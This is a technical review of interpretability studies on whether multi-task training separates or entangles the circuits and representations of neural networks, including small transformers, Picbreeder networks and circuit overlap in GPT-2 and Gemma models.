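Without a penalty, the median scores for the three hidden layers at the end of training were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28, so a typical important weight mattered for two or three rules. With a strong penalty, the score for the deepest layer rose to 0.88, while the first layer stayed much less specialised. The score probably overstates specialisation slightly, because a weight just outside the top quarter for a rule is counted as having no importance for that rule.

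A high score doesn't prove that the marked weights can compute the rule on their own. Shi and colleagues therefore set all weights to zero except those marked for one rule, then tested the network on every rule. With the strong penalty, the network stayed close to its original accuracy on the chosen rule and did worse on the others. Without the penalty, it lost some accuracy even on the chosen rule, although it kept about a quarter of its weights. Accuracy here is the share of output bits that are right, and guessing gets about half of them, so the results are less impressive than they look.

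Penalising the absolute size of the weights produced small, specialised sets, while penalising their squares produced larger, more mixed ones. This fits Schiffman's account of why squared weight decay favours redundancy. Spreading a total over many weights lowers the sum of their squares but not the sum of their absolute values.

Five tasks in one network can be tangled or fairly separate, depending on the penalty. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they forced most of a language model's weights to zero. The main experiments don't show how training on the other four rules affects the circuit for the fifth, because they include no network trained on only one rule.

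Shi and colleagues trained 15 single-rule networks, but only to compare the resources needed for training. These had the same hidden layers and the same penalty as three networks trained on all five rules. Nobody extracted the single-rule networks' important weights, which would directly test whether a rule needs more weights when the network also learns four others. The comparison would have to keep as many weights as each network needs to reach a set accuracy, instead of a fixed quarter of them. It would also have to account for the single-rule networks' better performance (87% of bits right, against 76%), since they might need more weights simply because they are more accurate. In another of the experiments, training put five times as much emphasis on one rule, and the runs in which that rule's accuracy improved most also tended to have larger sets of important weights for it (the correlation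 was 0.78).

The rule $a(a+b)$ is an addition followed by a multiplication. Shi and colleagues extracted the weights for addition and for multiplication, fed the output of the first subnetwork into the second, and recovered the combined rule without further training. With the stronger penalties, the connected subnetworks did at least as well as the full network. A researcher can therefore reuse the parts by connecting them, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network itself uses its addition weights to compute $a(a+b)$.

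### Three operations in one transformer

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained small transformers on addition, multiplication and $x^2+y^2$, all modulo 97. The operations shared every layer except the output layer. For each operation, Xu found the ten directions in which changing the weights most affected the loss on that operation, then removed those directions from the trained weights. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two operations by less than one point.

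Every major weight matrix, however, contributed to all three operations. When Xu compressed each matrix separately to rank 64, half the full rank in the smaller models, average accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%. Xu also looked at the main directions in which the weights had moved during training. Three were critical, and removing any one of them destroyed all three operations.

Xu concludes that the circuits are separate in the network's activations and entangled in its weights. The claim about activations is hard to accept as it stands, because the directions that Xu removed are in the space of weights. Addition also kept most of its accuracy without those directions, so they are at most a small part of the addition circuit. The claim about weights lacks a baseline, since Xu describes no network trained on a single operation, and such a network might be just as hard to compress.

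### Rules with labels and rules without

In both designs, the network computes every task on every input and has a separate output for each, so it never has to work out which task it faces. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, show how much difference having to identify the task makes. Their transformers continue sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of the previous two, modulo 127. Starting from 1, 2, the rule "add the last two numbers" gives 3, 5, 8. The rule "twice the last number plus three times the one before" gives 7, 20, 61.

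In one version of the task, a label before each number names the rule that produces it, and the rule can change at every step. In the other, each sequence follows one rule and has no labels. A two-layer model learned ten labelled rules but only two unlabelled ones. A four-layer model learned 20 labelled rules, and either more depth or more width was enough for a model to learn three unlabelled rules. When Chen and colleagues trained models on four unlabelled rules from the start, none of them, including one with 12 layers, learned to continue new sequences.

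The two-layer model was large enough for ten rules. Chen and colleagues prove that two layers can handle any fixed set of unlabelled rules, given enough neurons. Their construction checks the most recent numbers against every rule in the set and continues with a rule that fits. For sequences like these, it needs at most 753 neurons per rule in each MLP layer, or 7,530 for ten rules, and the trained model had 8,192. The comparison is rough because the construction leaves out normalisation. How many rules a network learns also depends partly on the order of training. When Chen and colleagues added the rules one at a time, a two-layer model learned five and a four-layer model learned ten.

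The construction also suggests how breadth could enlarge a circuit even when no features overlap. A network with ten possible rules needs machinery to rule out the nine that don't apply, which a network with only the addition rule does not need. However, a circuit search that uses only addition sequences might miss this machinery, because the constructed network still continues those sequences correctly after everything to do with the other nine rules is deleted. Such a search could return a circuit no larger than that of a single-rule network, while a search on a mixture of sequences would have to keep all ten rules. It is unknown whether trained networks work like the construction, but circuit searches in language models usually test one narrow task at a time.

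### One rule that turns into several

Chen and colleagues also hid some of the numbers in the sequences. With the addition rule, a network that can see the last two numbers needs only one formula:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2}$$

If the last number is hidden, it can still get the answer from the two before that, but with a different formula. If the last two are hidden, it needs a third:

$$q_t = 2q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} \qquad\text{or}\qquad q_t = 3q_{t-3} + 2q_{t-4}$$

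In the sequence 5, 8, hidden, hidden, for instance, the next number is $3\times 8 + 2\times 5 = 34$.

To see which formulas a trained model was using, the researchers gave it sequences of random numbers with the same gaps. Random numbers follow no rule, so formulas that agree on genuine sequences give different answers on random ones. The researchers recovered a different formula for each of three patterns of gaps, and these formulas matched the model's predictions 90% to 99% of the time.

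The network would usually be counted as having learned one task, but it needs a separate formula for each pattern of gaps, and longer gaps required deeper or wider networks, much as additional rules did. It is therefore unclear how many tasks it has learned. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison of GPT-2 small with the two-head network for indirect object identification, because GPT-2 small's more varied input might require as much machinery as several separate tasks.

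Training on one rule did not guarantee one mechanism even when every number was visible. Suppose each number is the sum of the previous three. Every such sequence also satisfies

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$$

which uses two numbers instead of three but reaches further back, so it cannot supply the first prediction. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues trained on a single rule used the original formula at the start of a sequence and switched to a shortcut of this kind later on. When the researchers made the first prediction count 40 times as much in training, a model that had used the shortcut kept to the original formula throughout. The weighting of the loss had changed the algorithm, while the task stayed the same.

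### Where the network represents the rule

If a network shares some of its computation across rules, parts of it might carry no information about which rule applies. Chen and colleagues looked for such parts with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. In models that had learned two unlabelled rules, probes on the first of two layers could not distinguish the rules, but probes on the second MLP layer identified the correct one about 98% of the time or more.

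A linear probe detects only information in a simple form. Working out which rule fits a sequence means comparing several numbers modulo 127, and a layer could hold much of that comparison in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Probes on the one-layer models stayed at chance at every site tested, yet one such model continued sequences from both rules with at least 99.5% accuracy. The probe results therefore don't establish that the first layer is shared and the second is rule-specific, although that would match the pattern of specialisation that Shi and colleagues found.

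They also changed the inputs to see which numbers the models relied on. For the unlabelled rules, they replaced the early part of each sequence with random numbers, so that only the last few followed a rule. All five models still continued the sequence correctly at least 98% of the time. For the labelled rules, they made every number random but kept the labels, and all four models applied the named rule to the last two numbers every time. Two of four models trained with gaps did worse on the same test, even with every number visible. These two always followed one rule but followed the addition rule only 29% and 59% of the time. The other two, trained the same way, followed both rules perfectly, so the learned algorithm can vary from run to run.

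These tests identify the information a model uses but not the heads or neurons that use it, so they don't show how many components the rules share. To find out, someone would have to ablate components and test each rule separately, as Shi and colleagues did with weights.

### Related tasks and more tasks

Chen and colleagues did train single-rule controls in one experiment, although they compared only accuracy. They varied how many of the possible examples of two unlabelled rules the network saw. With 30% of its examples and none of the other rule's, the second rule was learnable. Adding just 5% of the first rule's examples made the network fail on the second. The opposite happened with the first rule, which the network could not learn from 30% of its examples alone but did learn once it also saw half of the second rule's. Adding a task can therefore hurt or help within a single pair of rules,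 depending on the amount of data. (The case in which it hurt comes from a single random seed.)

Tasks can interfere when a network lacks capacity. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves that the information a shared representation carries about each task, summed over all tasks, cannot exceed its capacity plus the overlap among the tasks' answers. Unrelated tasks must therefore compete once capacity runs out. A lack of capacity cannot explain what happened with the two rules, because networks of the same size learned both when they had enough data.

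Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, varied the number of tasks over a wider range. They trained four-layer transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as multiplication and digit sums, and did the same with properties of permutations. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. The study includes a true single-task control, but it measured only what the networks represent, not their circuits.

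Researchers used linear probes to predict properties that the networks had not been trained on. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the score for whole numbers rose from 0.20 after training on one task to 0.37 after training on 16. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30. A network with random, untrained weights scored 0.22, so training on a single property of permutations added nothing that the probes could detect. A simpler network without attention did not show the same rise for whole numbers.

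Which tasks the network had seen mattered more than how many when Meng and colleagues taught it a new one. They gave each network 20 examples of finding the number before a given number:

| Earlier training | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including finding the next number | 72% |
| The same set without finding the next number | 17% |
| 16 tasks | 21% |
| 16 tasks, with twice as much training | 36% |

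The network trained on 16 tasks did much worse than the one trained on eight, even though its tasks also included finding the next number. One reason is that the total amount of training was fixed, so each task got less of it as tasks were added. Doubling the training recovered only part of the lost performance. Whether breadth appears to help therefore depends on which networks are compared, since performance improved enormously from four tasks to eight and then fell sharply from eight to 16.

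These results support the idea that tasks can share useful representations, but they don't show that sharing makes the circuit for any one task smaller. A network that represents more properties of a number might use a compact, general-purpose set of features or carry extra features that a given task doesn't need.

### How close these networks are to language models

A language model produces one kind of output and has to infer from the text what kind of prediction to make. The unlabelled sequences of Chen and colleagues resemble that most among these experiments, and the number of rules was a much tighter limit there than in the labelled version. If anything from these experiments carries over to language models, it may be that training on more tasks places greater demands on a network when it has to recognise the task as well as perform it.

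The evidence about tangled weights is less likely to carry over to language models. Shi and colleagues' network had 300 neurons in each hidden layer for five related rules, so it probably had little need to store unrelated features in overlapping directions. A penalty that neatly separates five rules might greatly reduce a language model's accuracy if it had to separate thousands of skills. The logic-gate networks had much less spare capacity, but their two binary inputs allowed only four combinations, apart from some added noise.

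Nothing suggests that the ambiguity of circuits goes away in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small may likewise be one of many valid circuits.

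## Whether many tasks separate or mix the variables a network represents

Many different circuits can perform the same task, but a trick that works for one task often fails on another, so training on more tasks might leave only the more orderly circuits. Most of the evidence for this concerns the variables that a network represents, such as the position of a city or the size of a shape, and so applies only indirectly to the circuits that compute and use those variables.

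### Fewer solutions for more tasks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on more tasks should end up with more similar representations, because fewer representations are good enough for ten tasks than for five. They call this the *multitask scaling hypothesis*. It is part of their larger claim that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of the world.

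The counting step is close to a truism. Any network that does ten tasks also does the first of them, so the networks that do all ten are a subset of those that do the first. The rest of the argument requires three more conditions. The tasks have to depend on the same underlying variables, or they have nothing useful in common. The network has to be large enough to hold a representation that serves them all. And training has to favour simple solutions, because a large network could also do ten tasks with ten separate mechanisms. Huh and colleagues think that deep networks do favour simple fits, with or without penalties such as weight decay. Schiffman's results are a reason for caution about this last condition, since weight decay led those networks to accumulate copies of one algorithm.

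The subset argument also implies that the smallest network that does all ten tasks cannot be smaller than the smallest one that does the first. Adding tasks may even rule out the most compact solution to the first task. Huh and colleagues accept something like this when they say that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts that are more efficient than a representation of reality. Training on more tasks can therefore shrink the circuit for one task only if training on that task alone would have produced a needlessly large one.

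Their own evidence is suggestive at best. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of a benchmark's tasks represented images more similarly to one another, but the models also differed in architecture, training data and overall quality. Alignment between language and vision models rises with the quality of the language model but reaches only 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The logic-gate networks of Méloux and colleagues also fit the hypothesis, because the number of valid explanations fell as gates were added.

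### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the hypothesis by varying the number of training tasks. The seven tasks were geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether a city lies inside a given shape. The transformers received each city only as an arbitrary code, never as coordinates. Park trained separate transformers on one, two or three of the tasks, and one on all seven.

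Networks trained on one task arranged the cities in very different ways, even when they differed only in their random starting weights. Those trained on distance formed thread-like structures, and those trained on angles formed a sheet. Training on two or three tasks made the arrangements much more alike. Park measured the similarity with CKA, an index with a maximum of 1 that compares which items two networks treat as similar. CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks that had no task in common. The single-task networks were about as accurate as the others, so better performance alone doesn't explain the convergence.

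The one exception was the task of determining whether two line segments cross. No network learned this task when trained on it alone, so there is no single-task circuit to compare with. Every network learned it when Park added any one of the other six tasks.

Most of the single-task networks did have a map, in that a linear probe could recover the coordinates. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, another account of the same experiments, attributes the difference to magnitude. The coordinates are present in all the networks, and training on more tasks amplifies them until they dominate the activations.

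Whether the seven-task network uses one map for everything is a separate question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that a variable can be read from a network's activations, and that the network uses that representation to produce its output. Testing the second claim requires changing the representation and checking whether the answers change.

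Park's next experiment offers evidence on this, though not by direct intervention. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and taught them to the seven-task network through one task at a time, mixing in the old data so that the network would not forget it. If the network used one representation of a city's position for all seven tasks, learning the position through any task should be enough for the others. Teaching the new cities through angles helped on every task, but teaching them through distances helped only with distances. Including some tasks in a training mixture even made the new cities harder to place on the map. Park suggests that the map may be fractured underneath, or that it may be sound but gradient descent may fail to update it properly. Either way, training on seven tasks did not guarantee a map that all seven could share for new cities.

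### Recovering two variables from yes-or-no answers

The strongest theoretical support for separation is a proof in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024). Under certain conditions, a network that answers enough questions about the same hidden variables must have a *disentangled representation*, in which each variable can be read out independently of the others.

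Each input in their set-up comes from a few hidden numbers. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of them, scrambled by a fixed random network, and has to answer several yes-or-no questions at once. Each question asks which side of a straight line the hidden point lies on. (With more than two hidden numbers, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) An ideal network gives the right probability for each answer. If $\mu$ is the average of the unscrambled measurements, $\sigma$ the noise and $t$ the number of measurements, that probability is approximately

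$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{c\cdot\mu - b}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a direction of length 1, $b$ is the position of the boundary along it, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Points with more confident answers lie further from the boundary.

A made-up case with two variables shows why this is enough to locate the point. Let $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ be 0.1. The first question is whether $x_1 > 0$, and the network's answer is 84%. That is one standard deviation above the boundary, so $x_1 = 0.1$. The second question is whether $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0$, and the answer is 16%, one standard deviation below. So

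$$0.6(0.1) + 0.8x_2 = -0.1, \qquad x_2 = -0.2$$

Anyone who has the two answers can calculate both variables. The network computes the answers from its internal state, so that state must contain the variables too.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the questions must *span* the variables, meaning that together they depend on every direction in which the point could move. If the second question had been whether $x_1 > 0.2$, the answer would again be 16%, but $x_2$ could be anything, and more questions about $x_1$ alone would not narrow it down. Second, there must be noise. Without it, an ideal network would answer "yes" and "no" with complete confidence, and a wedge of possible points would fit those answers.

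Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 units and then froze them. They trained a linear decoder on three quarters of the space to read the two variables from the units, and tested it on the remaining quarter. Its median $r^2$, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 across five networks, compared with 0.97 when the decoder had trained on all four quarters. So the networks encode the variables the same way throughout the space. However, only the decoder was new to the last quarter, because the networks had trained on the whole space.

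The decoder did better as the number of tasks rose, and the gap between its performance in familiar and unfamiliar regions shrank. In the ideal case, a third task adds nothing in two dimensions. But real networks make errors, which partly cancel as tasks are added. If the errors are independent, they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ tasks. With more hidden variables, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. For small GPT-2-style transformers, it was almost perfect from that point on. Adding noise could also partly replace adding tasks. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise generalised about as well as networks trained on 12, although they were less accurate during training.

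Once the network's answers are right, its output layer nearly guarantees that the variables can be read linearly, which makes the result less surprising. Each output is a weighted sum of the network's units, squashed to lie between 0 and 1 by a function that closely resembles $\Phi$. Inverting this function recovers the weighted sums, which are distances from the boundaries, and a further weighted sum of these distances gives the variables. The result leaves open how much circuitry the network needs to produce the right answers.

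The comparison with a single task also doesn't clearly favor training on many. A network that only has to say whether $x_1 > 0$ can ignore $x_2$ and represent one variable instead of two. The theorem does suggest that the number of variables stops growing, since after the first two suitable questions, the next twenty concern the same two variables. In language, though, new tasks often involve new variables. A model that learns both French and chess notation has to represent variables for each that the other doesn't need, and it isn't known whether broad text contains more tasks than variables.

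Language models also differ in how their tasks are combined. Vafidis and colleagues stress that the tasks should constrain the representation simultaneously, and say that networks that switch between tasks according to context typically don't form disentangled representations. They report, though, that their result still holds when the tasks are interleaved during learning. A language model gives probabilities for every possible next token at once, which is a little like answering many questions, but a given passage rarely requires all the model's skills.

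### Separate variables in shared neurons

When Vafidis and colleagues looked at individual units, they found that most responded to both variables, in the recurrent networks and the transformers alike. The variables were separate as directions in the network's activity but not as parts of the network. Two neurons are enough to show the difference:

$$n_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad n_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

If one neuron computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_1 - x_2$, half their sum is $x_1$ and half their difference is $x_2$. The representation is therefore perfectly disentangled, with the two variables along perpendicular directions. But a task that needs only $x_1$ has to use both neurons, and ablating either one corrupts both variables. A network with one neuron for each variable would need only one neuron for the same task. The first network is twice as complex by circuit size and thoroughly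 entangled by ablation, although a linear decoder would perform equally well on both networks.

Conversely, a tiny circuit can produce an answer without representing any of the variables separately, as the two-head network for indirect object identification presumably does. Evidence that training on many tasks separates the variables a network represents is therefore not evidence that it makes circuits smaller.

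*On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning* (Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier study with proper single-task controls and a stricter idea of separation. The researchers used three sets of computer-controlled images with known properties such as shape, colour and position. For each set, they created ten tasks, each a random smooth function of those properties. They trained one network on all ten tasks, with a shared part that processed the image and a separate output branch for each task. They also trained ten networks with the same architecture on one task each, using only that task's branch. They repeated the whole procedure with three random starts.

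On four standard scores of disentanglement, the shared part of the ten-task network almost always beat even the best of the ten single-task networks by more than one standard deviation. These scores are generally higher when single units track single properties, so networks like those of Vafidis and colleagues might score badly. This focus on single units makes the 2021 result somewhat more relevant to circuits, though Maziarka and colleagues did not ablate anything or count components.

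Two details weaken the case that training on more tasks caused the gain. When a ten-task network had one common output branch instead of ten, its scores fell, though not to the single-task level, so the branching architecture accounts for part of the gain. The single-task networks also seem to have discarded information, because decoders trained to reconstruct the picture from the shared part did well with the ten-task network and very badly with the single-task ones. A network that discards colour scores poorly on colour even if it doesn't mix colour with shape. It also wasn't clear that disentanglement was useful, since its effect on performance varied across sets of images.

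### The same picture from two networks

Narrow training can leave a network disorganized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point draws the whole picture. Any neuron's activity can be drawn the same way, which makes these networks unusually easy to inspect.

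The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the ones they liked from 15 images, and the site produced mutated offspring. The networks that generated the images started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Nobody set out to make the skull, whose ancestors were first symmetrical patterns and then something like a face. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues kept the first one's architecture (rearranged into regular layers), gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

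The two networks are very different internally. The evolved network computes 24 distinct patterns, most of them symmetrical, and uses different neurons for the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork of many more patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights, they found one in the evolved network that opens the mouth and another that closes an eye, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

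Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the match between left and right, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because a change to one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models.

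Kumar and colleagues checked whether an orderly representation was hidden in the trained network, spread over combinations of neurons as in the two-neuron example. The disorder remained when they looked at the main directions of activity and when they changed the weights in random directions. It also appeared with two other pictures and with the ReLU neurons that are common in ordinary networks.

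The trained network had only one picture to learn, yet it ended up more complicated than a solution that was available in the same architecture and that gradient descent did not find. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar case in a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found that it tracks the board with many narrow rules, some of them specific to particular squares. A tangled circuit in a pretrained model is therefore not, on its own, evidence that training on other tasks caused the tangling.

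The skull comparison warrants caution because it favours the evolved network, whose own output was the target and whose own structure was the architecture. The skull is also one of Picbreeder's best-known products. The two networks differ in how they grew, how long the search took and who was choosing, so the comparison can't isolate the fixed objective as the cause. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) helps a little, because it used the same evolutionary algorithm but gave it existing Picbreeder images as targets. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This points more to the objective than to gradient descent as the cause, and it is the only result here that directly concerns size.

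It is also debatable whether drawing a skull is a narrow task. Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as a small-scale analogue of everything a language model can do, with each point standing for one prompt. On that reading, the trained network is the one with the broad task. The evolved network's history could also be described as a long series of different tasks, one for each ancestor that somebody liked, which would make that network evidence in favour of variety.

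### Language models and the order of learning

There is little direct evidence on language models. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right all three times when asked to add up pencils, pens and erasers, but wrong all three times when the same numbers were given for chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence of separate mechanisms for adding different things. It might be, but a single adding circuit would fail in the same way if it received a poorer signal from the question about birds. GPT-4 gets both right, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the trained skull network also gives perfect answers. Only tests on the components could show whether the mechanisms are separate.

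They also describe how broad training could make things worse. A person learns arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both from the start, before it can do arithmetic reliably. It may therefore develop a separate set of arithmetic habits for calculus problems and never merge the two sets. This problem comes from the order of learning, not from a shortage of dimensions as in superposition. If it occurs, the model should contain redundant circuits for the same operation, each tied to a subject. One test would be to ablate the components that perform addition in one context and check whether the model can still add in another.

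### Making gradient descent tidier

Lehman and Stanley, two of the four people who proposed the original hypothesis, co-wrote two follow-ups from 2026, so these are not independent tests. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one, a "unified factored organizer", which compresses the first network's activations through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs them. Training penalises the first network for whatever the second fails to reconstruct, which pushes it towards regular patterns. When trained on a Picbreeder butterfly, the first network developed visibly more orderly neurons than an ordinary network with almost the same output.

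They then tried the method on division modulo 97, a grokking task like the modular addition of Nanda and colleagues. Comparing medians over eight runs, the fastest version needed about a twelfth as many training steps to generalise as a transformer with weight decay alone. A suitable penalty seems able to make networks somewhat more orderly without changing the task, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues saw when they penalised weights. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that orderly networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. However, faster generalisation does not measure circuit size, and the orderliness of the butterfly's neurons has so far been judged only by eye.

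Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked what good the order does. Their simplest case is the V-shaped function $y = |x|$, which a network can compute with a single slope for both arms:

$$y = k\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

The researchers repeatedly trained networks towards a different slope and back again, using only the right-hand side, and then checked the left. Hand-built networks that captured the symmetry preserved the left arm much better than networks trained from scratch. The evolved picture networks also forgot less than trained ones. As a control, the researchers trained fresh networks to copy the orderly representations. These forgot less too, so the benefit doesn't depend on some other quirk of the evolved weights. However, new data that breaks the symmetry or requires too large a change can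 destroy the orderly representations.

This test detects entanglement better than it detects fracture. A network with a separate slope for each arm is fractured, since it stores the same number twice. But training on the right arm would leave the left slope unchanged, so the network would pass the test. Forgetting happens when the same neurons affect both arms in unrelated ways. In language models, forgetting after fine-tuning is therefore a possible sign of shared components, but a poor guide to whether a circuit contains duplicates.

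None of these studies varied the number of pictures. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, with a label for which one to draw. They think that with enough skulls, the network might switch to one symmetrical mechanism for all of them, or might just accumulate more fragments and draw them more accurately. Counting the neurons needed for the first skull in each network would make this a test of circuit size. It would also be worth running a second series in which the added pictures have nothing in common with a skull, because the argument for breadth predicts an improvement only when the tasks share something.

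## Shared components across tasks in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has learned many related tasks, so researchers can check whether the circuits for two of them share components. A shared component may be a case of reuse, in which it performs the same operation for both tasks, such as copying a word. It may also be a case of entanglement, in which it does something different for each. Ablating the component damages both tasks in either case, so identifying shared components isn't enough to distinguish reuse from entanglement.

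### Names and colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared indirect object identification (IOI) with a task about coloured objects. The coloured-objects prompt gives a worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small performs poorly on this second task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They ran Wang and colleagues' path-patching search on both tasks.

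The prompts look very different, but both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the text and copy it. The two circuits follow the same outline. Some heads detect a repeated word ("John" in one task, "pencil" in the other), and later mover heads copy a name or a colour to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to reduce the movers' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads read the object from the question and direct the movers' attention to its colour.

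The IOI circuit has 29 heads and the coloured-objects circuit has 28. They share 25, which is 78% of the 32 heads in either circuit. The four heads found only in the IOI circuit are the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads do the same job. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

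The intervention required knowing the right answer, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that the model could have reached it unaided. Some of the gain also has little to do with reuse, because pointing the negative mover at the wrong colours lowers their scores directly, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads provide better evidence of reuse. Adjusting only those heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and under the full intervention the movers attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts. The connection between the inhibition heads and the movers therefore seems to work the same way for names and colours, even though the signal it carries is normally poor when the words are colours.

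Merullo and colleagues chose the second task because its strategy looked similar to that of IOI. They found much less overlap between IOI and other tasks. In a task about naming a year later than a given one, only 3 of the 18 components also belong to the IOI circuit. In a task about capital cities, 4 of the 16 components do, and all four are mover heads.

### How sharing can enlarge a circuit

A mechanism that serves several tasks may be larger than any one of them needs. For example, a mechanism that also copies colours and answers questions about capitals cannot depend on the unwanted name always being in the third slot, the way Adhikari's two-head network can.

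Suppose that a dedicated circuit for each task would need six heads. Alternatively, all the tasks could share a general mechanism of ten heads, with two more heads for each task. These numbers are made up, but they show how the totals change:

| Number of tasks | Total heads with separate circuits | Total heads with a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 |

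With sharing, the circuit for each task has 12 heads instead of six, but the network uses half as many heads in total across the ten tasks. A researcher who studies only one task would see just the larger circuit. Multi-task training could thus make each circuit larger while reducing the total number of heads the network uses.

In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits occupy 32 heads in total, compared with 57 if they shared none. Sharing saves 25 heads only if circuits dedicated to each task would be as large as the present ones. If each task needed only ten heads, separate circuits would occupy 20, and sharing would have saved nothing.

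The amount of sharing also seems to depend on model size. In a preliminary analysis of two larger GPT-2 models, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most directly affect the output on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also copy colours, though they are not among the most important heads for that task. A larger model may have more heads that can do the same job, with different ones contributing most on different prompts.

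### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Two circuits may also overlap because they share components that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with about two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science exam questions. For each prompt, they scored all the attention heads and MLP layers and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that they kept for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

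To measure whether a circuit is specific to its task, they ablated it and compared the damage with that from ablating the circuits for the other five tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A = \text{drop}_A(\text{circuit } A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\text{drop}_A(\text{circuit } B)$$

Here $\text{drop}_A$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$. With an improved version of edge attribution patching, they got these results:

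| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap (mean, in percentage points) | 0.7 | 29.4 |

When circuits are made of whole components, ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more task-specific, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

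Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP layers. The two Gemma models each have 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, and nearly all of the 24 components in the top 10% are MLP layers. If two circuits each contain 24 of the 26 MLP layers, they must share at least 22, regardless of the task. MLP layers cannot explain the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, because their main comparison excluded them.

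An MLP layer in Llama-3.2-3B, another of the five models, contains 8,192 neurons, and two tasks can use the same layer but rely on different neurons in it. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except those for the two sets of science questions. So some of the apparent entanglement comes from treating a whole layer as one component.

Some neurons evidently matter for several tasks, though. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks. Ablating random sets of the same size did little damage, so this isn't just the effect of losing a couple of thousand neurons. The experiment cannot show whether the neurons that matter for several tasks do the same thing in each.

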